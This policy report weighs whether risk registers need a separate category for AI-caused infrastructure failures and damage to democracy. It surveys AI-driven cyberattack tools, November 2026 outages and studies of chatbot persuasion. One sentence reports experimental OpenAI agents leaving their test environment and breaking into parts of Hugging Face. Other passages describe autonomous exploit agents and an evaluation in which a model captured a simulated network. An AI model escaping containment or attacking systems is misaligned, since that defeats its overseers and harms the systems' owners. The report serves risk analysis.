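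Officials also have little to measure yet. Kasirzadeh doesn't address where the critical thresholds lie. She acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments, and that the early warning signs are an open question. She responds to the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, because it makes people consider how risks interact. That is a good reason to study the interactions, but it doesn't give officials a way to tell when a country has become dangerously fragile.

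A national register can include a breakdown that doesn't end in permanent collapse, since one that lasted ten years would be bad enough to plan for. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that stops at catastrophe. But she recommends a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks building up across the system, and this is not quite a new category. She also thinks it is a mistake to study AI's social harms separately from its existential risks. Her argument therefore supports giving someone the job of looking at all the register's entries together, which officials could do without adding another one. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, likewise uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to widen the range of causes considered in debates about AI safety.

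### Where the lists of AI risks come from

Supporters of a separate category can point out that some researchers already use one. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has 13 categories, including one for democracy. That category covers the erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions. Another, "control", covers AI systems that act against human interests. The distinction fits the takeover case, in which the AI does what the government wants throughout.

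To make the list, the researchers searched three academic databases for terms such as "systemic risk" and "societal harm" alongside terms for AI. They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three people independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The researchers then did a rapid review to identify the risks the documents discussed, and grouped those risks under headings.

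This is a reasonable way to find out what academics write about, but it cannot establish that democracy is a separate kind of harm. The researchers call their work purely descriptive and did not judge whether any of the risks were plausible. They also acknowledge that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. They used the EU AI Act as a guide when choosing search terms and organising the results, and the Act already names democratic processes in its examples. Citing their list as independent evidence that the EU should treat democracy as a category would therefore be circular.

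The payments case has no obvious place among the 13 categories. "Security" includes cyber warfare and "economy" includes instability in the financial system, but no category is about infrastructure. The takeover case fits under "democracy", "power" and "fundamental rights", and would also fit under "irreversible change" if nobody could undo it. Many harms could be irreversible, so that category is bound to overlap with others.

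Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, give a reason for a separate category that doesn't depend on how many papers mention democracy. They argue that existing rules mostly address harm to individuals, for example by checking whether software treats people fairly, and so miss damage to institutions. Their basic point is sound, though they overstate it for the EU, whose definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* cites the example of subtly manipulative political messages that together change an election result without violating any individual's rights.

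This is a good argument under the unit test, but Sahoo and Chhawacharia have not yet shown that they have a better unit. They divide risks to democracy into seven categories, from the exclusion of whole communities to "systemic democratic fragility", and propose a severity score that would combine the views of different groups. They have yet to test the score on real failures, and they concede that some harms, such as the loss of civic trust, may be impossible to quantify.

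*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause. Its three main groups are misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social systems. In this scheme, an AI-run attack that stopped payments would be misuse. If AI systems at several banks reacted badly to one another and stopped payments by accident, that would be systemic. The distinction could help someone trying to prevent a stoppage, but a shopkeeper who couldn't take money would need the same help in either case.

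Grey and Segerie also sort risks by severity. Their examples of catastrophes, which they regard as generally recoverable, include a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial systems and the failure of democratic institutions. But they define a catastrophe as affecting roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is sixteen times the population in either invented case. A crisis in one country would usually affect far fewer people, so their examples suggest a lower threshold than their definition.

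### Reasons to leave the list alone

Opponents can accept that these harms are serious and still see no need for a separate category. If Richard Horne is right that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, the payments case fails the pathway test.

However, a large enough increase in scale can require a different response. If one bank's payments fail, its customers can use an account at another bank or borrow from someone who has one, but neither option works if every bank's payments fail. If AI turned a failure at one bank into a failure at every bank, the country would need a national fallback that no single bank has much reason to build.

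Another argument is that existing categories, such as cyber offence and harmful manipulation in the EU's Code, already cover the pathways. This is convincing for the payments case, because a new category would probably lead companies to test the same hacking abilities twice. It is less convincing for the takeover case, which harmful manipulation covers only in part.

A very broad category could also weaken the others. Suppose a law required developers to prevent the erosion of public trust in institutions, a phrase close to the taxonomy's description of its democracy category. Trust falls for many reasons, including that some institutions deserve distrust, and no developer could show that its model had played no part. Companies would probably submit a few pages of general reflections, and regulators would have to accept them for lack of a better test. Companies might then try the same approach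 with cyber offence, where better tests exist.

Legislators could reduce this risk by naming a narrower harm, such as the end of competitive elections. This would make clear what the category covered, but developers still couldn't test for that harm.

### Resilience instead of a new category

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI could transform society, but that people can and should keep control of it without drastic policies. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products and organisations must then change how they work.

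They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe the kind of failure that makes organisations cautious: a tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

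Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker works whether the sellers are computers or people, so regulators could introduce it without deciding whether algorithmic crashes were a separate kind of catastrophe.

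Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that good defences require, taking measures that would help however AI develops, and taking measures that assume AI will stay under human control. It also reports that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because forecasters have nothing like the records that insurers use to set prices. This is a problem for anyone who wants to move AI from Britain's list of chronic risks to its list of acute risks, because every acute risk needs a likelihood score.

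Critics have challenged the forecast behind this advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, and argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Even if AI is advancing faster than they expected, much of their advice still holds, because a country would then need backup payment systems sooner.

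A more direct objection in the payments case is that attackers could benefit from a new model long before defenders do. The evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from hospitals, courts and companies, which have reasons to be careful. A bank may spend years checking an AI system that a criminal gang would use without a safety review. Defenders might therefore not have the time that resilience depends on.

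A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praises the essay but points out that its argument does not apply to laws on present harms, including misinformation and deepfakes. So someone could agree that AI is a normal technology and still support a specific legal category for one of the harms it causes.

A separate category can also support resilience. Someone has to decide which systems to strengthen, how much protection is enough and who pays for it. An entry with a measure and a responsible body is one way to settle these questions, although the example of space weather shows that an entry does not guarantee preparation. The takeover case is harder for the resilience approach, because a government that wants to end elections has no reason to strengthen the courts and newspapers that could stop it. Keeping AI under human control would not help either, since the government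 controls the AI throughout.

### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposed a different way to organise a list in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). They describe each catastrophe by the critical system it damages, how the harm spreads, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, for instance, could damage the world's food supply. The harm spreads because dust blocks sunlight around the world, and prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

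This approach makes it easier to see when very different disasters need the same preparations. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight, so planners who compared them might invest in ways to produce food without much sun. If they considered each disaster separately, they could miss how valuable that investment was.

The payments case fits the framework fairly well:

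| | Asteroid impact | Payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The world's food supply | Payments, followed by the shops and deliveries that depend on them |
| How the harm spreads | Dust blocks sunlight around the world | The attack moves through digital networks, and businesses then cannot pay one another |
| What fails to prevent or limit it | Nobody can deflect the asteroid | Defences do not stop the attack, and no fallback keeps payments going |

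AI does not need its own row. It could help the attack spread faster or get past defences that would stop a human attacker. Avin and colleagues describe a similar cyberattack that spreads at the speed of digital communication, shuts down health and security systems, and disrupts mines and power plants. They add that a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, could make the attack spread faster and further. Planners using their approach would ask how to keep payments working after any attack or error, then which extra defences AI made necessary.

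The framework cannot settle whether the payments case is catastrophic. Avin and colleagues studied disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, and they define a "critical system" as one whose failure could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. A four-day stoppage in one country is far less severe than that. Officials can use the three questions for a national register, but they have to set their own threshold.

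The takeover case fits less well. People can survive under a dictatorship, so democracy is not obviously a critical system in this sense. It may make more sense to see democracy as a safeguard. Voters who can remove a government have some power to punish it for preparing badly for a disaster, and a free press can reveal the poor preparation beforehand. Avin and colleagues make a related point about the nuclear accident at Fukushima, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. A taskforce of ministers guarding against their own government would have a similar conflict of interest.

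This third part of the framework is also the hardest to use. Avin and colleagues put eight scenarios in a table of critical systems and ways of spreading, but found it difficult to add failures of prevention because each scenario then split into many. For example, a pandemic that starts because a country neglects to monitor animal diseases calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory accident. Listing every way a payment system could fail would be difficult for the same reason.

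### One category or two

This report has so far grouped system failure with democratic breakdown, mainly because both can do great harm with few deaths. A single category could cover both and use two units of measurement, just as California's definition uses casualties and property damage. A country with few specialists would then need only one team. The best reason for combining them is that each can make the other worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, distrust makes it harder to restore order after the blackouts. Conversely, a long payments stoppage might give a government an excuse to postpone an election. Two separate teams could miss both connections.

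The case for two categories is that the invented cases differ on all four tests. The payments stoppage is sudden, measurable in dollars and over within days, while the end of elections is gradual, measurable only on a democracy index and has no foreseeable end.

The responses may even conflict. A government might need emergency powers over banks and networks to end a payments stoppage quickly, but preventing a takeover requires other institutions to limit such powers. An agency responsible for both would sometimes have to argue both for and against emergency powers, and it would probably favour them if it answered to ministers.

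Two categories are therefore better for a national register, with a note in each about how it affects the other. Britain's register already includes linked scenarios, so officials would not need a new way to record the connection. The choice matters less in a law for AI developers, because the same company would have to assess both risks and could consider how they interact.

### Counting one thing twice

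Whichever categories officials choose, some events will fit more than one. Suppose the payments case appears under both "cyberattack" and "digital resilience failure", and an analyst adds up the losses under every heading. The total will include $12 billion of lost output and 24 deaths from that case, twice the real figures. This mistake is easy to spot with one event but much harder in a total for 87 risks. The usual remedy is to count each event under one main heading and cross-reference it under the others.

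People who argue that democracy must be a separate category can also count evidence twice. Kasirzadeh, the taxonomy paper, Sahoo and Chhawacharia, and Grey and Segerie all treat damage to democracy as a serious risk, but they partly repeat a shared set of ideas, so they are not four independent judgements. The taxonomy paper cites Kasirzadeh's scenario as an example of how risks could accumulate. Sahoo and Chhawacharia built their seven categories on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of AI risks, and Grey and Segerie cite an earlier version of the same work when they say that democratic institutions might fail.

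A heading in any of these lists shows that someone found it useful to group certain risks together. A reader has to look at the evidence under the heading to find out whether the harm is likely, how bad it would be, or whether it needs its own entry. For instance, counting the papers that mention AI-run attacks on payment systems would show how much the subject worries researchers, but a bank would learn more about the risk by hiring someone to try to break into its systems.

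## How AI could stop systems that many countries depend on

By late 2026, criminals and spies were using AI to break into organisations in many countries, so people deciding whether to treat AI-caused disruption as a separate category of catastrophic harm no longer have to rely on hypothetical scenarios. Most of the evidence concerns break-ins, though, which are only the first step in stopping a system. An attacker who reads a power company's email harms the company but doesn't interrupt the electricity supply.

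To paralyse a system that many countries depend on, a failure would have to meet three conditions. It would have to reach several countries, so that neighbours could not easily help one another. It would have to disable the main providers and the alternatives people would switch to at the same time. It would also have to outlast reserves, such as the cash in people's wallets or the diesel in hospital generators. In the payments case, all payments stop at once and four days is long enough to empty many wallets, but the failure stays inside one country, so it does not meet the first condition.

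AI could contribute to a wider failure in at least four ways. It could make attacks faster and cheaper, help attackers reach thousands of organisations through one supplier, make the same mistake in many firms, or leave operators unable to work without it.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

Someone who wants to stop a service has to find a weakness, get into the operator's computers, reach the ones that run the service and shut them down. Then they have to keep engineers from restoring it before reserves run out. The evidence from 2026 mostly covers the early steps.

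On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that attacks computer networks using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its developer said he meant it for authorised security tests. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which gives an intruder powers that ordinary users lack. The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run sophisticated attacks.

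Three days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case its analysts had seen of attackers automating both the search for weaknesses and the attack itself, with no human involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that studied new fixes for popular web software, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and wrote and ran an attack on that flaw. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI speeding up attackers' work, but a monthly count doesn't show who or what found each flaw.

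Switzerland then confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two days earlier, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre had announced in *Hot topics* (2026) that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and it has not explained why the count changed. It is also uncertain whether electricity, water and telecommunications providers were among the targets. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* lists them as targets, but The Hacker News mentions them only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure.

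Other countries reported similar attacks that week. Italy's incident response team described agents that broke into many systems within a few hours, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026) adds that the European Commission confirmed a breach of its personnel, medical and translation systems by attackers using ARTEX. The British agency mentioned downtime on some internet-facing services, the closest any of these cases came to a stoppage.

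Simulations can show what a model might do later in an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that a model can link many steps together, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a bank whose staff are watching. An attack may also start without a criminal. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) recounts how experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment in July and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

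Attackers using AI have met the condition of reaching many countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, in which attackers it linked to the Chinese state had automated 80–90% of the work. A year later, another Chinese espionage group used the AI hacking tool ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Neither campaign made essential services fail together, let alone for longer than reserves last. Most of the known attackers wanted information or money, and attackers with those aims usually prefer their victims to keep operating.

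Easier attacks could lengthen outages indirectly by causing many at once, even though breaking in faster does not itself make an outage longer. If 200 companies needed help in the same week, there might not be enough specialists, and the last company to get help could run out of reserves while it waited. A government could prepare by deciding in advance who gets help first.

### One supplier, many customers

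Companies have to give some suppliers access to their systems. A backup service, for instance, must be able to read the files it copies. An attacker who takes over such a supplier can use this access to reach its customers. If the attacker then disables something all the customers need, they fail at the same time.

In October 2026 attackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and Microsoft found that they had used ARTEX to automate what they did next. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that they tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica. That is about 7% of the environments they tried, but still a large number to reach through one supplier. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack "enabled access" to more than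 2,250 environments, which could be mistaken for the number compromised.

The Optimizely attack came closer to a simultaneous failure. Companies use Optimizely to show different versions of a web page to different visitors, so its code runs on their sites. *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that on 16 November an attacker used a flaw in the service to put malicious code on at least 178 sites for about 16 hours. This let the attacker reach the BBC, CNN, the bank HSBC and others without breaking into each one separately.

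But the code was designed to steal card details and cryptocurrency, which works only while customers can use the sites. If the attacker had blanked the pages instead, 178 organisations would have been briefly disrupted, but most of their customers could have read other news or visited a bank branch. To paralyse a country, an attacker would have to compromise a supplier that essential services cannot do without even briefly. Faulty software can do this without an attacker. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers in many countries.

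Relying on one supplier can also make repair quicker. Once Optimizely fixed its own service, its customers did not need 178 separate repairs. Recovery takes far longer if the attacker has used the supplier to damage each customer's own machines, because engineers have to restore them one by one. How long a supplier failure would last therefore depends on where the damage is, as well as how many customers the supplier has.

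AI companies are also becoming suppliers of this kind. According to the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, disclosed in November that someone had replaced an add-on in its systems with a malicious version, which up to 5,000 users may have received. The add-on connects Cursor to Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. An attacker could do this without using AI, but the harm would still spread through people's use of AI tools.

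### The same error in many firms

AI could also stop a system without anyone attacking it. Banks increasingly use software to decide which payments look fraudulent, and many could end up buying it from the same few companies. If one widely used model flagged an unusual but harmless pattern as fraud, such as a surge of spending after tax refunds, every bank using it might block those payments. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or AI model.

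When banks share an AI model, they are more likely to stop processing payments at the same time. Suppose ten banks each have a fraud filter with a 1% chance (an illustrative figure) of wrongly blocking all payments on a given day. If the filters fail independently, the chance of all ten failing on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If the banks share one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 1 in 100. In both cases, an average of 0.1 filters fail per day, so a regulator who inspected each bank separately would find the same level of risk and could miss the danger of all ten failing together.

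Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. Two banks with the same model may give it different data, update it at different times, or ask staff to review its decisions. Whether they would fail together depends on these details, which a regulator would have to collect from every bank.

This pathway could easily cross borders, because AI companies sell the same models around the world. But the disruption probably wouldn't last long enough to meet the duration condition. A bank that noticed the problem could switch off the filter and accept more fraud for a day, provided it still had another way to approve payments.

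None of the major failures in November 2026 had this cause. The nearest historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated systems amplified one another's actions even though they were different programs. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint investigation that September.

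US regulators found that an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed a major share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then started trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster, although there were hardly any more real buyers.

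The market recovered because an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. This gave other buyers time to return, and the price steadied when trading resumed. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m., roughly 15 minutes later. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share.

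The crash shows that automated systems can turn a single decision into a market-wide failure within minutes. It ended before anyone's reserves ran out. Pausing a share market works well because few people are harmed if they cannot trade for five seconds, or even an hour. Pausing a payment system is harder because after a few hours the pause itself starts to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

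### Operators who can no longer work by hand

People get worse at tasks they stop practising. An organisation that gives a task to an AI system may keep trained staff at first, then stop giving them practice, and eventually stop replacing those who retire. The loss of skill does not show until the AI system fails, and the remaining staff may then be unable to run the service even if the rest of the equipment is intact.

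This process could make an outage from any cause last longer. A storm might bring down an AI system that schedules trains, and engineers might need three days to restore it. If human schedulers could have run half the trains in the meantime, then replacing them with AI made the outage worse, even though the storm started it.

Air traffic control in the United States partly illustrates how such a disruption might begin. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an AI system called SMART to predict congestion and recommend changes to flights. It extended SMART to all 22 regional control centres on 10 November 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. Humans still make the decisions. In October, House Democrats had asked for an audit, saying front-line staff had received limited training and the system might interfere with experienced controllers'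 judgement.

Three days after the nationwide launch, a network failure disrupted radio and radar at 17 of those centres while nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers and pilots used whatever still worked to land the flights safely, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The controllers still had the skills they needed, as expected so soon after the launch. The same emergency after ten years of following SMART's recommendations would be a much better test of whether controllers keep those skills.

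Lost skills could stop a service in many countries only if operators in all of them lost the same skills and their AI systems failed at about the same time. No recorded failure in 2026 met those conditions. Lost skills are unusually easy to check for, because a regulator can order an operator to run without its AI system for a day.

### What caused the failures of November 2026

Many digital services failed in mid-November 2026, but the reported causes are much more ordinary than AI. It was natural to wonder whether AI was behind all the failures, because the FBI issued its warning about AI on the day flights stopped, and Google issued its own on the day of the Optimizely attack.

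InfoCity compiled a timeline of the events, Cimpanu covered the Optimizely attack and the Microsoft outage in his newsletter, and Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) described the later findings about the flights.

| Event | Extent | Reported cause | AI shown to be involved? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 outage, 12–13 November | Nearly a day, mainly affecting email | A software bug from July | No | InfoCity; Cimpanu |
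| US flight stoppage, 13 November | Less than five hours; more than 18,000 cancellations over three days | A faulty router installation | No | Travel Noire |
| Optimizely compromise, 16 November | 178 organisations, about 16 hours | An attacker used a flaw in the platform | No | Cimpanu |
| Chase fault, 16 November | Delayed bank transactions, including transfers involving other banks | A software error at the bank | No | InfoCity |

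Three of the four were accidents, and investigators have not shown that AI played a part in any of them. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) reports that authorities found no evidence that a single campaign caused the wider set of American disruptions. Apple's services also failed on 17 November, and the company blamed an internal update.

Optimizely is the least certain case. The attacker might have used AI to find the flaw or write the code, and people outside the group responsible may never know. AI's role is best described as "not shown" because people found and exploited flaws like this long before AI could help them. The Chase finding depends partly on trusting the bank's statement that it had no sign of a cyberattack. A bank has reasons to prefer that explanation, but a claim of a hidden attack would also need evidence.

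Investigators learned most about the flights, and their later findings made a role for AI look less likely. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had installed a router in Arkansas without knowing about a defect in the main fibre-optic line. Excessive traffic then spread through a backup copper line and overwhelmed older equipment. 97.1 The River's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's manufacturer said its equipment had not failed. The transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation on 2 December, so the assignment of blame may still change, but all three accounts concern routers. Officials and the company behind SMART also deny any link with the new AI system. The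 timing made it reasonable to ask about a link, but there is no other evidence for one.

Ten days after the Chase fault, The Blaze's article on AI attacks, *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), said that JPMorgan Chase had suffered a cyberattack. It noted that nobody had confirmed a role for AI, but readers could easily conclude that the bank had suffered an AI attack. InfoCity reports that extortionists had made claims about the bank, but that these were unconfirmed and did not explain the fault.

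Officials can make the same mistake. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence for the link to a Chinese model. He may have had secret intelligence that the public cannot check. Swiss officials dealing with similar attacks on cooling systems pointed to vulnerable equipment whose owners had not taken the recommended precautions.

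The harm attributable to AI is the part that would not have happened without it, so proof that an attacker used AI is not enough to determine how much harm to attribute to it. In the payments case, suppose investigators concluded that the gang could have stopped payments for one day without AI. If the losses were spread evenly over the four days, $1.5 billion of the damage would have happened anyway, and the other $4.5 billion would be attributable to AI. This estimate depends on judging what the gang could have done without AI, which investigators can rarely observe.

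A smaller intrusion in early November shows how hard it is to judge AI's role. According to InfoCity, the security company Barracuda described an attacker who took over about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours, with signs that ARTEX was involved. The attacker got in with a former contractor's key that nobody had cancelled. A human could have used the same key, perhaps more slowly, so AI may have affected how many accounts the attacker captured but not whether the break-in was possible.

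Findings about what caused a disaster can also change years later. Five years after the flash crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working near London, and said his fake sell orders had contributed to it. A register that records how much AI contributed to each disaster should therefore let officials revise its figures.

The month's largest stoppages came from familiar faults, and the confirmed AI attacks caused little disruption, which supports the view that existing register entries are enough. Supporters of a new category can reply that one badly installed router grounded flights across the United States, so an attacker might not need to do much to achieve the same result. This is a sound warning about fragile networks, but it is a better argument for fixing them than for putting AI in the title of a register entry.

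### What limits the damage, and how reliable the limits are

Many essential services have spare equipment because engineers expect things to break. During the flight stoppage, some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) reports that the FAA then went back to older routers that had been in place for 25 years. An attacker who wants to stop a service for days must also disable the spares, some of which may not be connected to the internet.

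Backup equipment helps less if it shares a weakness with the equipment it replaces. In Arkansas, the excess traffic spread through the backup copper line. Organisations also remove old equipment when they modernise, because running two systems costs more than running one. A company may therefore have several backups that all depend on the same cloud provider or AI model.

Keeping networks separate gives a different kind of protection, because an AI agent that spreads quickly through one network still needs a route into the next. Aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that communicates directly with other aircraft, and the ground failure did not affect it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. In the same week, the energy company Equinor was dealing with a cyberattack on part of its office technology, but InfoCity reports that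 its production continued.

Operators sometimes stop a service themselves because they cannot tell how far an intruder has got. Japan's research institute RIKEN disconnected its Fugaku supercomputer after a break-in. That was sensible for a research machine, but if a payment operator did the same, payments would stop even if the attacker had never reached the payment system. Restarting could take a while even if the attacker had damaged nothing, because the operator would first need to be confident that the network was safe.

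Defenders can use AI too. In an earlier 2026 report, Google's analysts described an attacker who planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw and code probably developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the company's discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack. John Hultquist, the chief analyst in Google's threat group, argues that defenders will have to use AI agents or risk falling behind. Google sells such defences, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but people working by hand probably could not keep up with intrusions that take less than three hours.

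Current attack tools also make defenders' work somewhat easier. Help Net Security quotes Google's finding that they "trade stealth for velocity", which leaves traffic that security teams can spot. Google expects later versions to be harder to detect. Detection helps only if someone can act on it quickly, and many organisations are slow even to install security updates. Authorities now recommend installing critical updates within 24 hours, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии*. A hospital or power company may need longer to check that an update won't stop its service.

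Officials also could not count on an AI company to end an attack by shutting off its model. ARTEX can work with models from several companies, and the automated system Google found used some models that ran locally. Cutting off one provider could still slow an attacker, particularly if the replacement model was less capable.

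## How AI could damage democratic institutions

People notice within hours when an attack stops payments, but damage to a democracy is harder to see because a country can keep holding elections long after they have stopped being fair.

AI could damage democratic institutions by changing what voters believe or making them doubt everything they see. It could also help a ruler watch and silence opponents and replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Researchers have studied the effects on voters far more, partly because they can run experiments on voters. But the takeover case depends mostly on the effects on the state, because a party that deceives voters can still lose the next election, while a ruler who controls the police and the courts may never have to face a real one.

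### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, then gave a new rating. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people about 2–3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, which AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* notes was about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements.

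The researchers ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in those countries moved by up to 10 points. The largest shift came among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Most of them had probably given the subject little thought, while nearly every American already had an opinion of Trump.

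Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature's press release on the study, so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim. They had also agreed to the conversation, which most voters have not.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by having 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models and comparing their opinions with those of a control group. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the common fear that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses.

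A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. They also took a small model that anyone can download and used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help or safeguards.

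More persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model using every method together would shift opinions by 15.9 points but get about 30% of its factual claims wrong, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since instructing a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that a model short of evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

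Some of the same researchers later tested AI against skilled persuaders, including debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
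|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

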